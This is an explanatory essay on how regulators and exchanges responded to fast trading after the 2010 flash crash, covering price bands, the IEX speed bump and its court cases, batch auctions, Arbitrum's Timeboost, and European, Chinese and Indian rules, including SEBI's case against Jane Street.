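Regulators started with single shares. From June 2010, all American exchanges paused trading in an S&P 500 company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. In September regulators extended the rule to the rest of the thousand largest companies and some exchange-traded funds. By October it had stopped trading in about a dozen shares, which exposed two faults. The pause began only after a price had moved 10 percent, so it could not prevent the trade that triggered it, and a single mistaken trade could set it off.

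Berman and many in the industry preferred price bands, which prevent trades outside preset limits. American exchanges began to introduce them in April 2013. Shares of the largest companies may not trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If the bands had existed in 2010, Procter & Gamble's shares could not have gone from a loss of 23 percent to one of 36 percent in a minute. The SEC had already banned stub quotes in November 2010.

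The rule for market-wide halts changed at the same time. The old rule required the Dow to fall at least 10 percent, and on 6 May it fell only about 9 percent from the previous day's close. The new rule stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6 percent at its low on 6 May, so the new rule would have stopped the share market at around 2:45, shortly before the worst trades in single shares. It would also have prevented trading during most of the recovery.

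Trading pauses for single shares were already in force when Knight's router went wrong in August 2012, and 37 shares still moved by more than 10 percent. A rule based on price changes over the previous five minutes may never trigger a pause if a price moves steadily for 45 minutes.

### Later crashes

The next big test came in government bonds, which the price bands on shares do not cover. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes fell by 16 basis points and rebounded, with no clear news to explain it. In a joint report the following year, American regulators found no single cause. Fast trading firms kept quoting, but in smaller amounts, while banks' dealers widened their spreads and at times stopped offering bonds for sale. The fastest firms had also kept trading in the futures market in 2010, but in 2014 there was no sale on the scale of Waddell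 & Reed's.

On 24 August 2015 the price bands contributed to the trouble. American shares opened sharply lower after falls in China, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly funds. Some funds fell by more than a third, although the shares they held fell far less. To keep a fund's price in line with the value of its holdings, arbitrage firms have to know what those holdings are worth and be able to trade them. With many holdings paused or not yet open, firms could do neither with confidence, so they held back. The bands prevented trades at a penny, but they also interrupted the arbitrage that would have corrected the prices.

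Pauses in one market can cause trouble in another for the same reason. On 7 October 2016 the pound lost about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading and recovered most of it within minutes. When the Chicago exchange paused its currency futures, some banks lost the price they relied on to set their own quotes. This may have led some to withdraw, according to a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The bank regarded the fall as one of a series of such events in fast electronic markets.

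A pause can also last too long. During a record surge in American natural gas futures one 27 January, the New York Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for two minutes instead of five seconds during the market's close, according to Bloomberg's *The Two Minutes That Made Traders Lose Faith in the Gas Market*. The long pause distorted the day's official closing price, and traders were still angry more than a week later.

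On 2 May 2022, European shares had a crash much like the American one. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and a selling program began selling the rest in pieces, getting through $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The main Swedish index fell by as much as 8 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. European exchanges have their own pauses for single shares, but no halt covers the whole continent. British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in 2024. The bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader was able to override a pop-up warning.

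American stock markets first halted trading under the 2013 market-wide rules in March 2020, on four days during the panic over Covid-19. Prices did not recover within minutes, because the falls reflected real news. In April 2025 the S&P 500 lost more than 10 percent in two days after the American government announced new tariffs, but neither day's fall reached the 7 percent needed to trigger a halt.

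The new rules have therefore dealt well with absurd prices in single shares and less well with sudden falls that spread between markets. Sudden falls have also continued in markets such as bonds and currencies, where much of the trading happens outside exchanges.

### Bostrom's use of the crash

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the flash crash as an example of simple programs interacting in ways that nobody expected. The evidence supports this, since the selling program did respond to volume that the fast firms were creating by trading among themselves, which probably made the fall faster. But long-term sellers so outnumbered long-term buyers that prices might have fallen a long way without the interaction, and nobody has measured how much of the drop it caused.

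He also points out that sensible professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and that the program will keep following it after the assumption fails. The crash is the best example of this in his account. Volume is usually a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but on 6 May it was a very bad one. The regulators' staff drew the same conclusion. The program had no advanced intelligence and followed a one-line rule. Waddell & Reed's staff could have chosen a rule that took account of the price.

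Bostrom adds that automation also helped end the crash, because the exchange's pause took effect faster than any person could have stepped in. That is true of the futures market, as far as one event can show. In the stock market, the automatic safeguards were part of the problem, because each firm had set its own limits and the programs stopped at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium with half the crowd standing and half sitting. The pause in Chicago stopped everyone at once, and traders knew exactly when trading would resume.

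## The IEX speed bump and other attempts to make speed worth less

The pauses and price bands introduced after the flash crash take effect only when prices move sharply, so they do nothing about ordinary races for stale quotes. Reformers have tried to make winning those races less profitable by delaying orders, executing them in batches, and auctioning the head start.

Michael Lewis's best-selling book *Flash Boys* (2014) made the delay famous. Its subject is Brad Katsuyama, a finance executive who concluded that fast firms were profiting at ordinary investors' expense and set up a trading venue called IEX with his colleagues to stop them. Lewis called the stock market "rigged", which the SEC's chair denied before Congress. The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in June 2016.

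### Thirty-eight miles of cable

Orders sent to IEX pass through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The coil delays cancellations by the same amount, so by itself it doesn't help a market maker win a race. A sniper's order that enters the coil 3 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation also leaves 3 microseconds before the cancellation does.

Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil and reach IEX directly, according to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022). IEX therefore learns of a price change before an order sent in response to it can trade, so its computers can protect a customer's order by repricing it in the meantime.

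Suppose a pension fund is offering shares on IEX at $10.00 when the price rises to $10.01 on an exchange 200 microseconds away. A fast firm at that exchange needs 5 microseconds to respond, and IEX's computers need 20 microseconds to act on the news. (Only the length of the delay is real in this example.)

| Microseconds after the price change | With the coil | Without the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 205 | The fast firm's order enters the coil | The fast firm buys at $10.00 |
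| 220 | IEX raises the fund's offer to $10.01 | IEX reacts too late |
| 555 | The order arrives and finds nothing at $10.00 | – |

Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The coil's delay is slightly longer than the longest of those trips. By the time an order leaves the coil, IEX has received news of every price change that had already happened at those data centres when the order entered it. The delay does not protect against an investor whose better research has not yet moved prices anywhere.

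### Quotes that step aside

For several years, IEX repriced only certain hidden orders. Displayed orders, which other traders can see, lacked this protection. In August 2020 the SEC approved a displayed version called D-Limit (discretionary limit), and IEX launched it that October, according to The TRADE's *Citadel Securities loses ‘Flash Boys’ appeal*.

An algorithm called the crumbling quote indicator monitors prices on other exchanges. When it predicts that the best price for a share is about to change, it switches on for two milliseconds, and IEX usually moves D-Limit bids down a cent and offers up a cent. The signal was on for an average of 0.007 percent of the trading day, or about 1.64 seconds, but 24 percent of IEX's displayed volume traded in that time, about 3,400 times the average rate for the day.

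IEX's figures for early 2020 are less extreme but show the same pattern. The signal was on for 0.026 percent of the time in January and 0.125 percent in volatile March, and between 22 and 24.4 percent of displayed volume traded while it was on. In London, races took up about 22 percent of trading in the largest shares. Though the measures differ, both suggest that about a fifth of trading on an exchange happens when prices are about to move.

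### Citadel Securities against the SEC

Citadel Securities asked the Washington court to overturn the approval. It argued that the surge was a sign of busy trading, not latency arbitrage. A large investor who buys from every exchange at once makes quotes disappear, which can switch on the signal. D-Limit would then raise the price for that investor too.

The court replied that only a few firms have the technology to aim at two-millisecond windows. Large investors can also avoid the problem by sending their IEX order slightly earlier, so that it leaves the coil just as their other orders arrive elsewhere. The SEC found that brokers generally do this already. Citadel Securities doubted that finding, but no firm that commented on the proposal had said it couldn't time its orders this way.

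Citadel Securities also said the signal caught orders it placed on behalf of small investors. But the firm sells those customers the shares itself instead of passing their orders to an exchange. It buys shares for its own account, so it controls the timing of those orders. IEX's data showed the same pattern without the firm's trades.

According to Global Trading's *IEX Welcomes Ruling on SEC D-Limit Order Approval*, the firm also claimed that the law does not allow exchanges to delay executing orders. American rules stop exchanges from trading at prices worse than the best displayed quote elsewhere, but only if that quote is available "immediately". If a 350-microsecond delay had not counted as immediate, traders could have ignored IEX's displayed quotes.

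On 29 July 2022 the court rejected the challenge. It only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, and it gives the agency "great deference" on technical questions. The ruling is good evidence that the approval was defensible, but weaker evidence that the signal identifies only latency arbitrage. Nobody in the case claimed that latency arbitrage was illegal.

The SEC had earlier rejected a delay proposed by another exchange, Cboe EDGA. That delay would have lasted four milliseconds, about eleven times as long as IEX's, and applied only to orders that would trade against standing quotes. Market makers could have changed their quotes while those orders waited, at any time of day. The SEC said Cboe had not shown that latency arbitrage was happening on its exchange.

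### From shares to options

In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan for an options exchange with the same delay. IEX would use a signal based on quotes from eleven other exchanges to cancel or reprice options quotes that were about to become stale.

Market makers have a harder job in options than in shares. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but around 1.5 million options, because each share can have options with many strike prices and expiration dates. When a share price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes, while a sniper can choose the most outdated ones. Investors also depend more on market makers in options, where they supply over 99 percent of the standing quotes. Listed options trade only on exchanges.

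IEX said that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in a decade. That fits its argument, but spreads can widen for many reasons.

Citadel Securities, which accounts for about 30 percent of American trading in options on shares, sued again. It disputed that latency arbitrage existed in options markets, and argued that the new exchange would discriminate unfairly between traders and burden competition. On 29 May 2026, the Atlanta court ruled against the firm on every point.

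The judges supported their account with some weak evidence. They stated that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, a worldwide estimate extrapolated from 43 days of share trading in London. They also cited a firm that lost money on only one day in four years to show what latency arbitrage can earn. That record matches Virtu's, but millions of small market-making trades could also produce it. Neither point was about options.

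The SEC acknowledged that the mechanism would directly benefit some of IEX's market makers over other types of traders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*.

### Who went to court

Exchanges also sued the SEC in these years, over rules that affected their income.

| Date of ruling | Who sued | What they opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
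| 5 July 2022 | Three groups of exchanges | A single plan for distributing share prices | Partly won |
| 29 July 2022 | Citadel Securities | IEX's D-Limit order | Lost |
| 14 October 2025 | Cboe Global Markets, an exchange group | A lower cap on exchange fees and a smaller minimum price step | Lost |
| 29 May 2026 | Citadel Securities | IEX's options exchange | Lost |

The 2022 plan would have merged several existing plans for distributing market data, but the court found that one of its features conflicted with the Securities Exchange Act, according to Mealey's *Portion Of SEC Market Consolidation Plan Not In Line With Securities Law* (2022). Sommers, Feith and Archer's *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright* (2025) reports that Cboe argued in 2025 that the SEC had no authority to cap fees across the industry, and that the court disagreed. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds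 SEC Tick Size/Fee-Cap Rule, but Its Future Remains Uncertain* (2025) describes the rule's future as uncertain despite the ruling.

A smaller price step could hurt fast market makers, whose spreads in the busiest shares are often stuck at one cent, just as the switch to prices in cents hurt earlier market makers. Even so, the lead challenger was an exchange group.

In these cases, the largest fast firm could not stop a small exchange from making speed less valuable. D-Limit had been running for almost two years when Citadel Securities lost, so the lawsuit didn't delay it. But four cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Firms can also influence rules through comments and lobbying, and courts never review rules that regulators decide not to propose.

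The fast firms did not all take the same side either. The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges filed a brief supporting Citadel Securities in the D-Limit case, while XTX Markets, a London firm that invests heavily in machine learning, supported the SEC. XTX makes its money from forecasting, so it could gain if speed mattered less.

### An auction every tenth of a second

A batch auction would reduce the value of speed for everyone trading on the exchange that adopts it, whereas IEX protects only particular orders. In *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, Budish (2015) proposed holding these auctions at intervals of, for example, 100 milliseconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the interval without seeing anyone else's. At the end, the exchange would add up the bids and offers and execute all trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Unfilled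 orders would carry over to the next auction. Orders from earlier intervals would take priority over later ones, but arriving first within an interval would give no advantage.

Suppose a fast firm learns of news after 50 microseconds and a slow one after 150, and the next auction takes place at 100,000 microseconds. Both firms hear about anything that happens in the first 99,850 microseconds in time to change their orders. Neither hears in time about anything in the last 50. The fast firm has an advantage only if the news breaks in the 100 microseconds between:

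chance that a lead matters = lead / length of interval = 100 / 100,000 = 1 in 1,000

If every London race had been decided by a lead of 100 microseconds, a typical large share would have had about one race every two days instead of 537 a day.

| Speed lead | 10-millisecond interval | 100-millisecond interval | 1-second interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds, a common winning margin in London | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
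| 100 microseconds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 milliseconds, microwave against fibre from Chicago | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

If batch auctions ran every 10 milliseconds, a firm using fibre would still be at a disadvantage for a fifth of the news from Chicago. Batching removes most of the value of a faster chip, but the intervals must be longer to remove most of the value of a faster route.

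Auctioning shares at intervals also makes equally fast firms compete on price instead of speed. In the Astoria example, the first buyer got shares worth $7.79 for $7.75. In an auction, several firms would see the news before the interval ended and try to outbid one another, pushing the price to about $7.78, where a buyer still makes a cent per share. If several firms bid $7.78, they would split the shares. The seller, even if too slow to cancel, would get three cents more per share.

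Exchanges have little experience with such auctions as their main way of trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Batch auctions helped in British dark pools, but those pools take their prices from other exchanges, so the result does not show what would happen if a main exchange set its prices in batches.

In 2015 Budish pointed out that regulators want strong evidence before they require a new market design, but that evidence can come only from somebody trying it. He suggested a pilot in one part of the US government bond market.

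### Why an exchange might not want the race to end

Budish also asked why no exchange had adopted batch auctions if they were such a good idea. He pointed to the difficulty of getting traders to move together, unclear regulation, and vested interests in the current system.

He later developed the last of these with Robin Lee and John Shim. *How Much Screening Buys a Second* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that exchanges do not adopt the remedy because they earn rents from selling speed. Competition keeps trading fees low because any exchange can match a buyer with a seller, but only Nasdaq can sell a fast connection to its own matching engine.

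Suppose 50 firms each pay an exchange $20,000 a month for its fastest connection:

50 × $20,000 × 12 = $12 million a year

If an exchange switches to batch auctions, trading firms no longer need to pay it for speed. The exchange may attract more trading, but its rivals can copy the design and win that trading back, and then none of them can sell much speed. A newcomer such as IEX has less of this income to lose, which may be why a newcomer introduced the speed bump.

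The evidence from the courts is mixed. Established exchanges backed Citadel Securities against IEX, which fits the argument, but they also had a commercial reason to oppose a competitor. Cboe's proposal for a four-millisecond delay shows that an established exchange group may want to slow some traders down if that helps it attract market makers.

### Selling the head start on a blockchain

An exchange could keep the income by auctioning the time advantage. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions in bulk before recording them on the Ethereum blockchain, has done this since 17 April 2025. Its system, Timeboost, sells an "express lane" for one minute at a time. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The winner's transactions go straight through, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds, more than 500 times as long as IEX's delay.

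Before Timeboost, Arbitrum processed transactions in order of arrival. Because delays in transit are partly random, traders sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. The failed copies still cost money, and anyone can see them. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, use these copies to measure wasteful racing, which traditional exchanges keep hidden.

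In their model, a trader's chance of winning equals his share of all the copies sent. If N traders compete for a prize V and each copy costs C, each trader sends:

copies per trader = (N − 1) / N² × V / C

With ten traders, a $10 prize and a cost of 10 cents a copy, each sends 9 copies. Together they spend $9 to win $10, and each makes an average profit of 10 cents. Auctioning a time advantage gives the losing bidders less reason to send copies. The winner sends more than they do, but the total falls. Part of the money traders would have spent on copies goes to the platform as the winning bidder's payment.

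Capponi and Zhu tested this by comparing Arbitrum with four similar networks over the two months before and after the launch. They counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other. Relative to the other networks, these duplicates fell by about 0.7 standard deviations on Arbitrum, while its revenue from auctions and repeated failed transactions rose by about as much. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, duplicates fell by 36 to 44 percent, depending on which market conditions they adjusted for.

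Only one network in the comparison changed its rules. Other events on Arbitrum that spring could have affected the result, and the statistical uncertainty is hard to judge with five networks. But the fall appears in both analyses, and the model predicts a fall.

A longer study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), found less encouraging results across 494,608 Timeboost auctions up to April 2026. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74 percent of them. About 30 percent of express-lane transactions failed. The overall failure rate on Arbitrum fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 12.6 percent, so some of the waste may have moved into the express lane.

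The auctions raised about $7.1 million, or roughly $14 a minute. In early 2026 Kairos began offering a service for arbitrage between Arbitrum and outside exchanges, which let traders pay per transaction instead of for a whole minute. Selini and Wintermute began using it and bid less often themselves. From mid-February, Kairos won about 91 percent of the auctions. Because the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, the price fell when the strongest bidders competed less, from between $10 and $30 a minute to less than $6.

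The two studies are compatible because Capponi and Zhu's data end two months after the launch, when rivals were still competing for the express lane. Together they suggest that an auction can reduce racing, but that a few well-funded firms may end up holding the advantage and paying less for it over time.

Capponi and Zhu present the auctions as an option for traditional exchanges, partly because an exchange could keep the revenue. But the auction would not protect investors the way a batch auction does, because the winner could still trade against stale quotes, with a bigger lead than before. Market makers would still have to widen their spreads to cover the losses, and more of the money would go to the exchange instead of to engineers.

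### The case against slowing markets

Investors pay for the protection IEX gives to those quoting there. A fund manager who sees 1,000 shares on IEX at $10.00 may find that the price is $10.01 when the order arrives, and pay $10 more. The SEC's view is that this rarely happens to ordinary investors because the signal is on so briefly, but it is on when a buyer most wants the old price. Investors gain overall only if D-Limit attracts enough extra quotes, at good enough prices, to make up for the ones that move.

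In Brolley and Cimon's model, which Adadurov and colleagues summarise, a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one. Spreads could then widen on the faster exchange while narrowing on the slower one, and a study of the slower exchange alone would miss the widening.

In another study described by Adadurov and colleagues, Menkveld and Zoican find that a faster exchange lets market makers update stale quotes sooner but leaves fewer ordinary orders waiting to trade with them when a sniper arrives. In their model, greater speed widens the spread only when news arrives often compared with ordinary orders. A slower exchange could therefore help investors in shares with frequent news and hurt investors in shares with little news.

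Slower trading also hurts market makers if they can't change their quotes while they wait. Some markets on Ethereum are pools of two currencies that set their price by a formula and update it only when someone trades. Ethereum processes transactions in blocks about 12 seconds apart. Between blocks, the price on a faster exchange such as Binance may move, and an arbitrageur can then trade with the pool at the old price.

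Adadurov and colleagues calculated how much of this exposure would disappear if the pools updated every second instead. If price changes followed a bell curve, their typical size would grow with the square root of time, and the reduction would be:

1 − √(1/12) = 71 percent

In data from June to August 2026, the reduction was 84.5 percent. The price did not change in 73 percent of seconds and tended to move in occasional jumps, which are less likely to catch a pool that updates every second. The researchers also found that a pool on the slower schedule could match the faster one's spread only by turning away at least 84.5 percent of better-informed traders. A pool open to everyone can't turn traders away, but a firm that chooses its customers can, which gives market makers another reason to want small investors' orders.

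The pools' experience shows that a delay helps the people supplying quotes only if they, or the exchange, can use the time to react. It is not evidence against batch auctions, because market makers in those auctions can revise their quotes until the last moment.

Batch auctions also make every investor wait. A person buying shares for retirement would not notice a tenth of a second, but a trader hedging an option or buying the same share on several exchanges might. The best interval is uncertain. Fricke and Gerig, also cited by Adadurov and colleagues, estimate that it is a few seconds for a typical share in the S&P 500, much longer than the 100 milliseconds in Budish's example. An interval that long would remove nearly all the value of a microwave link, but would also leave investors unsure of the price for longer.

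## How governments limited fast traders: Europe, China and India

IEX chose to slow down its own market, and the SEC only had to approve the plan. Other governments have put limits on the trading firms themselves. European law requires them to hold a licence and control their programs, and China has moved their computers out of the exchanges' buildings. India has impounded about $570 million from Jane Street, which it accuses of manipulating prices.

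### Europe: licences and kill switches

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013. Until then, many firms that traded only their own money needed no licence there. The act required every high-frequency firm trading on a German exchange to have one. Firms in Germany had six months to apply and foreign firms had nine, though a licence from another EU country was enough. Traders also had to label the orders their algorithms sent, and exchanges had to charge extra for excessive numbers of messages.

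The EU took a similar approach in all its member states with MiFID II, a law on financial markets that it passed in 2014 and applied from 3 January 2018. It treats a firm as high-frequency if the firm uses colocation or similar equipment to cut delays, lets programs decide on orders without a person, and sends many messages. The threshold is an average of two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across a whole exchange. Over an 8.5-hour trading day, four a second comes to:

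4 × 30,600 seconds = 122,400 messages

High-frequency firms need a licence and must record every order, including cancelled ones. Any licensed firm that trades by algorithm, fast or slow, must test its programs before using them and block orders that break its limits on price, size or number of messages. It also needs a "kill" function that cancels all its unfilled orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and once a year the firm must check that its systems could handle twice their busiest recent traffic.

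Knight lacked two of these safeguards in 2012, a working limit on outgoing orders and a procedure for switching the system off.

Exchanges must also limit how many orders a member sends for each trade, using this ratio:

orders sent / trades completed − 1

A firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes 20 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 49. The law sets no maximum, so each exchange chooses its own, though exchanges earn money from fast firms. Colocation remains legal, but exchanges must offer it on equal terms, including the length of the cables.

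These measures did not end the race for speed. The eight-nanosecond response that MacKenzie inferred from 2023 data occurred on Eurex, a German exchange, ten years after the German act and five years after MiFID II took effect. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates market regulation in the EU, reviewed the rules on algorithmic trading in 2021 and found no fundamental problems. But the rules' main purpose was to keep trading orderly, not to reduce the value of speed.

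Europe's rules have a mixed record on orderly trading. They did not stop Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022, but they did make the failure easier to punish. In 2024 the German regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's Frankfurt unit about €13 million for weak controls on algorithmic trading, on top of the British fines. Compliance probably costs small firms the most relative to their size, since a firm needs testing and monitoring staff whether it trades in one market or fifty. If so, the rules may slightly protect large firms that already have such staff.

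The EU's latest revision, which member states had to put into national law by 29 September 2025, does little to limit speed. Its main change for fast trading is to the rules on trading halts, and exchanges must now publish the principles they use to set the halts.

### China: counting orders, then moving servers

China's regulators began by counting orders. Since October 2024, firms that trade shares by program have had to report to their brokers or exchange before they start, and high-frequency traders have faced closer supervision. According to Bloomberg's *China clamping down on high-speed traders, removing data servers*, the stock exchanges apply that label to an account that sends more than 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or more than 20,000 in a day. Chinese exchanges trade shares for four hours a day, so the daily threshold works out at:

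20,000 / 14,400 seconds = 1.4 messages a second

China's threshold of 20,000 messages a day is about a sixth of the European one for a whole exchange. The Chinese test also doesn't measure how fast a trader reacts. A slow program that adjusts thousands of small holdings can exceed the threshold, while a sniper that sends 15,000 messages a day, each within microseconds of news, can stay under it.

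The number of high-frequency accounts fell by 20 percent in the first half of 2024, to about 1,600. The rules had not yet taken effect, so they could have caused the fall only if traders were preparing for them. Officials had also threatened to charge high-frequency traders higher fees, but had not done so by January 2026.

In January 2026 Chinese regulators moved to limit trading speed directly. The first sign was a rumour, reported in a Chinese newspaper and repeated in Global Trading's *China HFT crackdown accelerates with potential co-location limits*, that brokers would have three months to remove customers' equipment from the exchanges. On 16 January Bloomberg reported that futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had ordered brokers to move customers' servers out of their data centres. The Shanghai Futures Exchange wanted high-speed customers out by the end of February and everyone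 else by 30 April. Foreign firms could put servers in the data centres only through local brokers, so the order affected Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Jump Trading, among others.

Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and China's regulator did not comment. But Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* (2026) gave much the same account three days later and also covered stock exchanges. The trade press then described brokers carrying out the move, so the order is fairly certain. The futures exchanges' preliminary plan to add two milliseconds of delay to any server connecting from an outside computer room is less certain. Finance Magnates' *China to Squeeze HFTs out of Exchange Data Centers* describes the combination of removal and delay as unlike anything in other major markets.

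Suppose orders from two fast firms reach an exchange in 50 and 55 microseconds, and an ordinary customer's order takes 10,000. Both firms move to a building nearby, which adds 100 microseconds, and the exchange delays their orders by another 2,000. Their orders now take 2,150 and 2,155. Their lead over the ordinary customer has shrunk by about a fifth, but the first firm still beats the second by 5 microseconds because both were delayed equally.

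The firms moved nearby. According to *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban*, brokers rushed to find space in neighbouring data centres and expected little disruption.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange went further that summer, closing the fast data feed on its internal network and leaving only a slower one for customers outside. Zhou, Fang and Liang (2026) reported in *Server Rack Rents Near Shanghai Stock Exchange Surge* that the monthly rent for a standard server rack near the exchange's data centre had risen from about 7,000 yuan to 10,000. Racks were in short supply, and an employee of one fund said that some rents had risen several times over. The rise to 10,000 yuan adds 36,000 yuan a year for each rack, or about $5,300. That is much less than the roughly $20,000 a month that some American firms once paid for a faster connection inside an exchange.

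Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre, so a rack one kilometre closer gains more time than the three microseconds that decided the race for Astoria shares. An exchange can equalise cable lengths inside its own building, but not easily across a whole district. The technology chief of a large Chinese broker told Zhou and colleagues that the new system sets uniform delays for everybody's data. The funds are nevertheless paying more to be close, so part of the money from racing goes to landlords, as on the route from Chicago. The higher payments suggest that the funds expect distance to matter.

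The effect on the firms' returns is much less clear. An industry source told Zhou and colleagues that the change hurt arbitrage and the very fastest trading most, though these make up a modest part of trading volume. Share prices fell when the news came out, and the Shanghai index dropped about 2.1 percent between 14 and 16 January (Asia Times, 2026). But regulators had also tightened the rules on buying shares with borrowed money that week, and falling share prices do not measure what fast traders earn. Citadel Securities had its best quarter on record after the futures exchanges' deadlines had passed, so anything it lost in China was small compared with its gains elsewhere.

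### India: one day in January 2024

India's case concerns a single firm, Jane Street. On 3 July 2025 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused four Jane Street companies of manipulating share indexes and barred them from trading. SEBI published its reasons in a 105-page interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India sent to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

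The alleged scheme depended on the options market being much larger than the share market. Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and traders could buy options on it that expired every week. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains when it falls. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in these options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 shares, counting each option as the value of shares that would gain or lose as much. About 1.6 million traders bought or sold the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks. A firm could therefore move the index by trading the shares and profit from a much larger position in the options.

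The index opened about 3 percent down that day after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, its largest member. SEBI's account of Jane Street's trading is as follows, in billions of rupees:

| Time | Bank shares and futures | Index options, as an equivalent amount of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–9:22 | Bought 5.7 in the six largest banks | Built a bearish position of 87.5 |
| 9:15–11:46 | Bought 43.7 in all | Built a bearish position of 321.1 in all |
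| 11:49–15:30 | Sold 53.7 | Closed some options and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 | Gained 7.3 |

SEBI argues that the morning purchases held up the index, which made calls expensive and puts cheap. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at those prices, then pushed the index down by selling the shares. It could afford to lose money on the shares because its options position was more than seven times as large. For each 1 percent that the index fell, the two positions would change by:

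options: 321.1 × 0.01 = gain of 3.2 billion rupees

shares and futures: 43.7 × 0.01 = loss of 0.4 billion rupees

SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It alleges that on six other days the firm waited until late in the session, then traded heavily in the direction that suited its options. On 10 July 2024, Jane Street sold 28 billion rupees of bank shares and futures in the last hour while holding a bearish options position of 442 billion. The options pay out according to the shares' average price in the last half hour. Traders call such late trading "marking the close", and the practice is much older than electronic trading.

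Neither pattern required microsecond speed. The firm's morning purchases on 17 January took two and a half hours and averaged about 290 million rupees a minute ($3.4 million, at the rate of about 85 rupees to the dollar implied by SEBI's total). The trades required a lot of capital. In early 2025 the firm's foreign units held an average of 153 billion rupees ($1.8 billion) of Indian government bonds, largely as security for their trading. A slower firm with that much capital could have made most of the same trades.

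### The money and the evidence

SEBI impounded 48.4 billion rupees, the options profits from all 21 days. It refused to deduct the roughly 2 billion rupees Jane Street lost on shares and futures, treating those losses as a cost of the scheme. Fortune (2025) put the impounded sum at $570 million and the firm's total trading gains in India at $4.3 billion in a little over two years. The 21 days covered by the accusation produced about an eighth of those gains. SEBI has not yet investigated the rest, and it accepts that large profits do not prove wrongdoing.

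SEBI has strong evidence on the size of Jane Street's trades but weaker evidence on their effect on prices. In most of the 12 shares, the firm accounted for between 15 and 25 percent of all trading while it was buying on 17 January. To measure the effect on prices, SEBI added up the price change at each of the firm's trades. The total for ICICI Bank was 1,653 rupees, although the share started at 994 rupees and fell slightly. The total can be this large because, when buyers pay the offer and sellers accept the bid in turn, every purchase counts as a rise even if neither quote moves. The measure is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but it cannot show how far the firm moved the index.

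SEBI also chose most of the days it examined from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. That would have left out any days when the same trading lost money, so the sample exaggerates how reliably the trading made money.

Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "manage overall delta", or control how much it would gain or lose when the index moved. The shares it bought on the morning of 17 January offset only about a seventh of its options position, so they did little as a hedge. In July 2025 the firm told its staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage, according to press reports.

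The option prices in SEBI's order allow a rough test of the arbitrage defence. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike price amounts to agreeing to buy the index at that price, so the two option prices imply a level for the index:

implied index = strike price + call price − put price

At the end of the first minute of trading, with a strike price of 47,100:

47,100 + 389 − 155 = 47,334

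The index itself stood at 46,814, 520 points below the level the options implied. Jane Street bought the bank shares and sold the index through options, as an arbitrageur would have. By 9:22 the gap had shrunk to 9 points, with the options implying 47,186 and the index at 47,177. Most of the narrowing came from the rise in the shares, but the level implied by the options also fell. The evidence from those eight minutes favours the firm, because options traders had already valued the index above its market level before the firm made most of its purchases.

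But an arbitrageur sells about as much as it buys, and in those minutes Jane Street sold about 15 times as much through options as it bought in the six largest banks. The excess was a bet that the index would fall. The firm was also still buying shares more than two hours after the gap had closed, though new gaps may have opened. It began selling them before noon, whereas an arbitrageur would normally have kept them until the half hour that set the options' final value. Betting on a fall after bad news from the largest bank is legal, so the case depends on why the firm bought and sold the shares. SEBI infers the motive from the pattern of trades.

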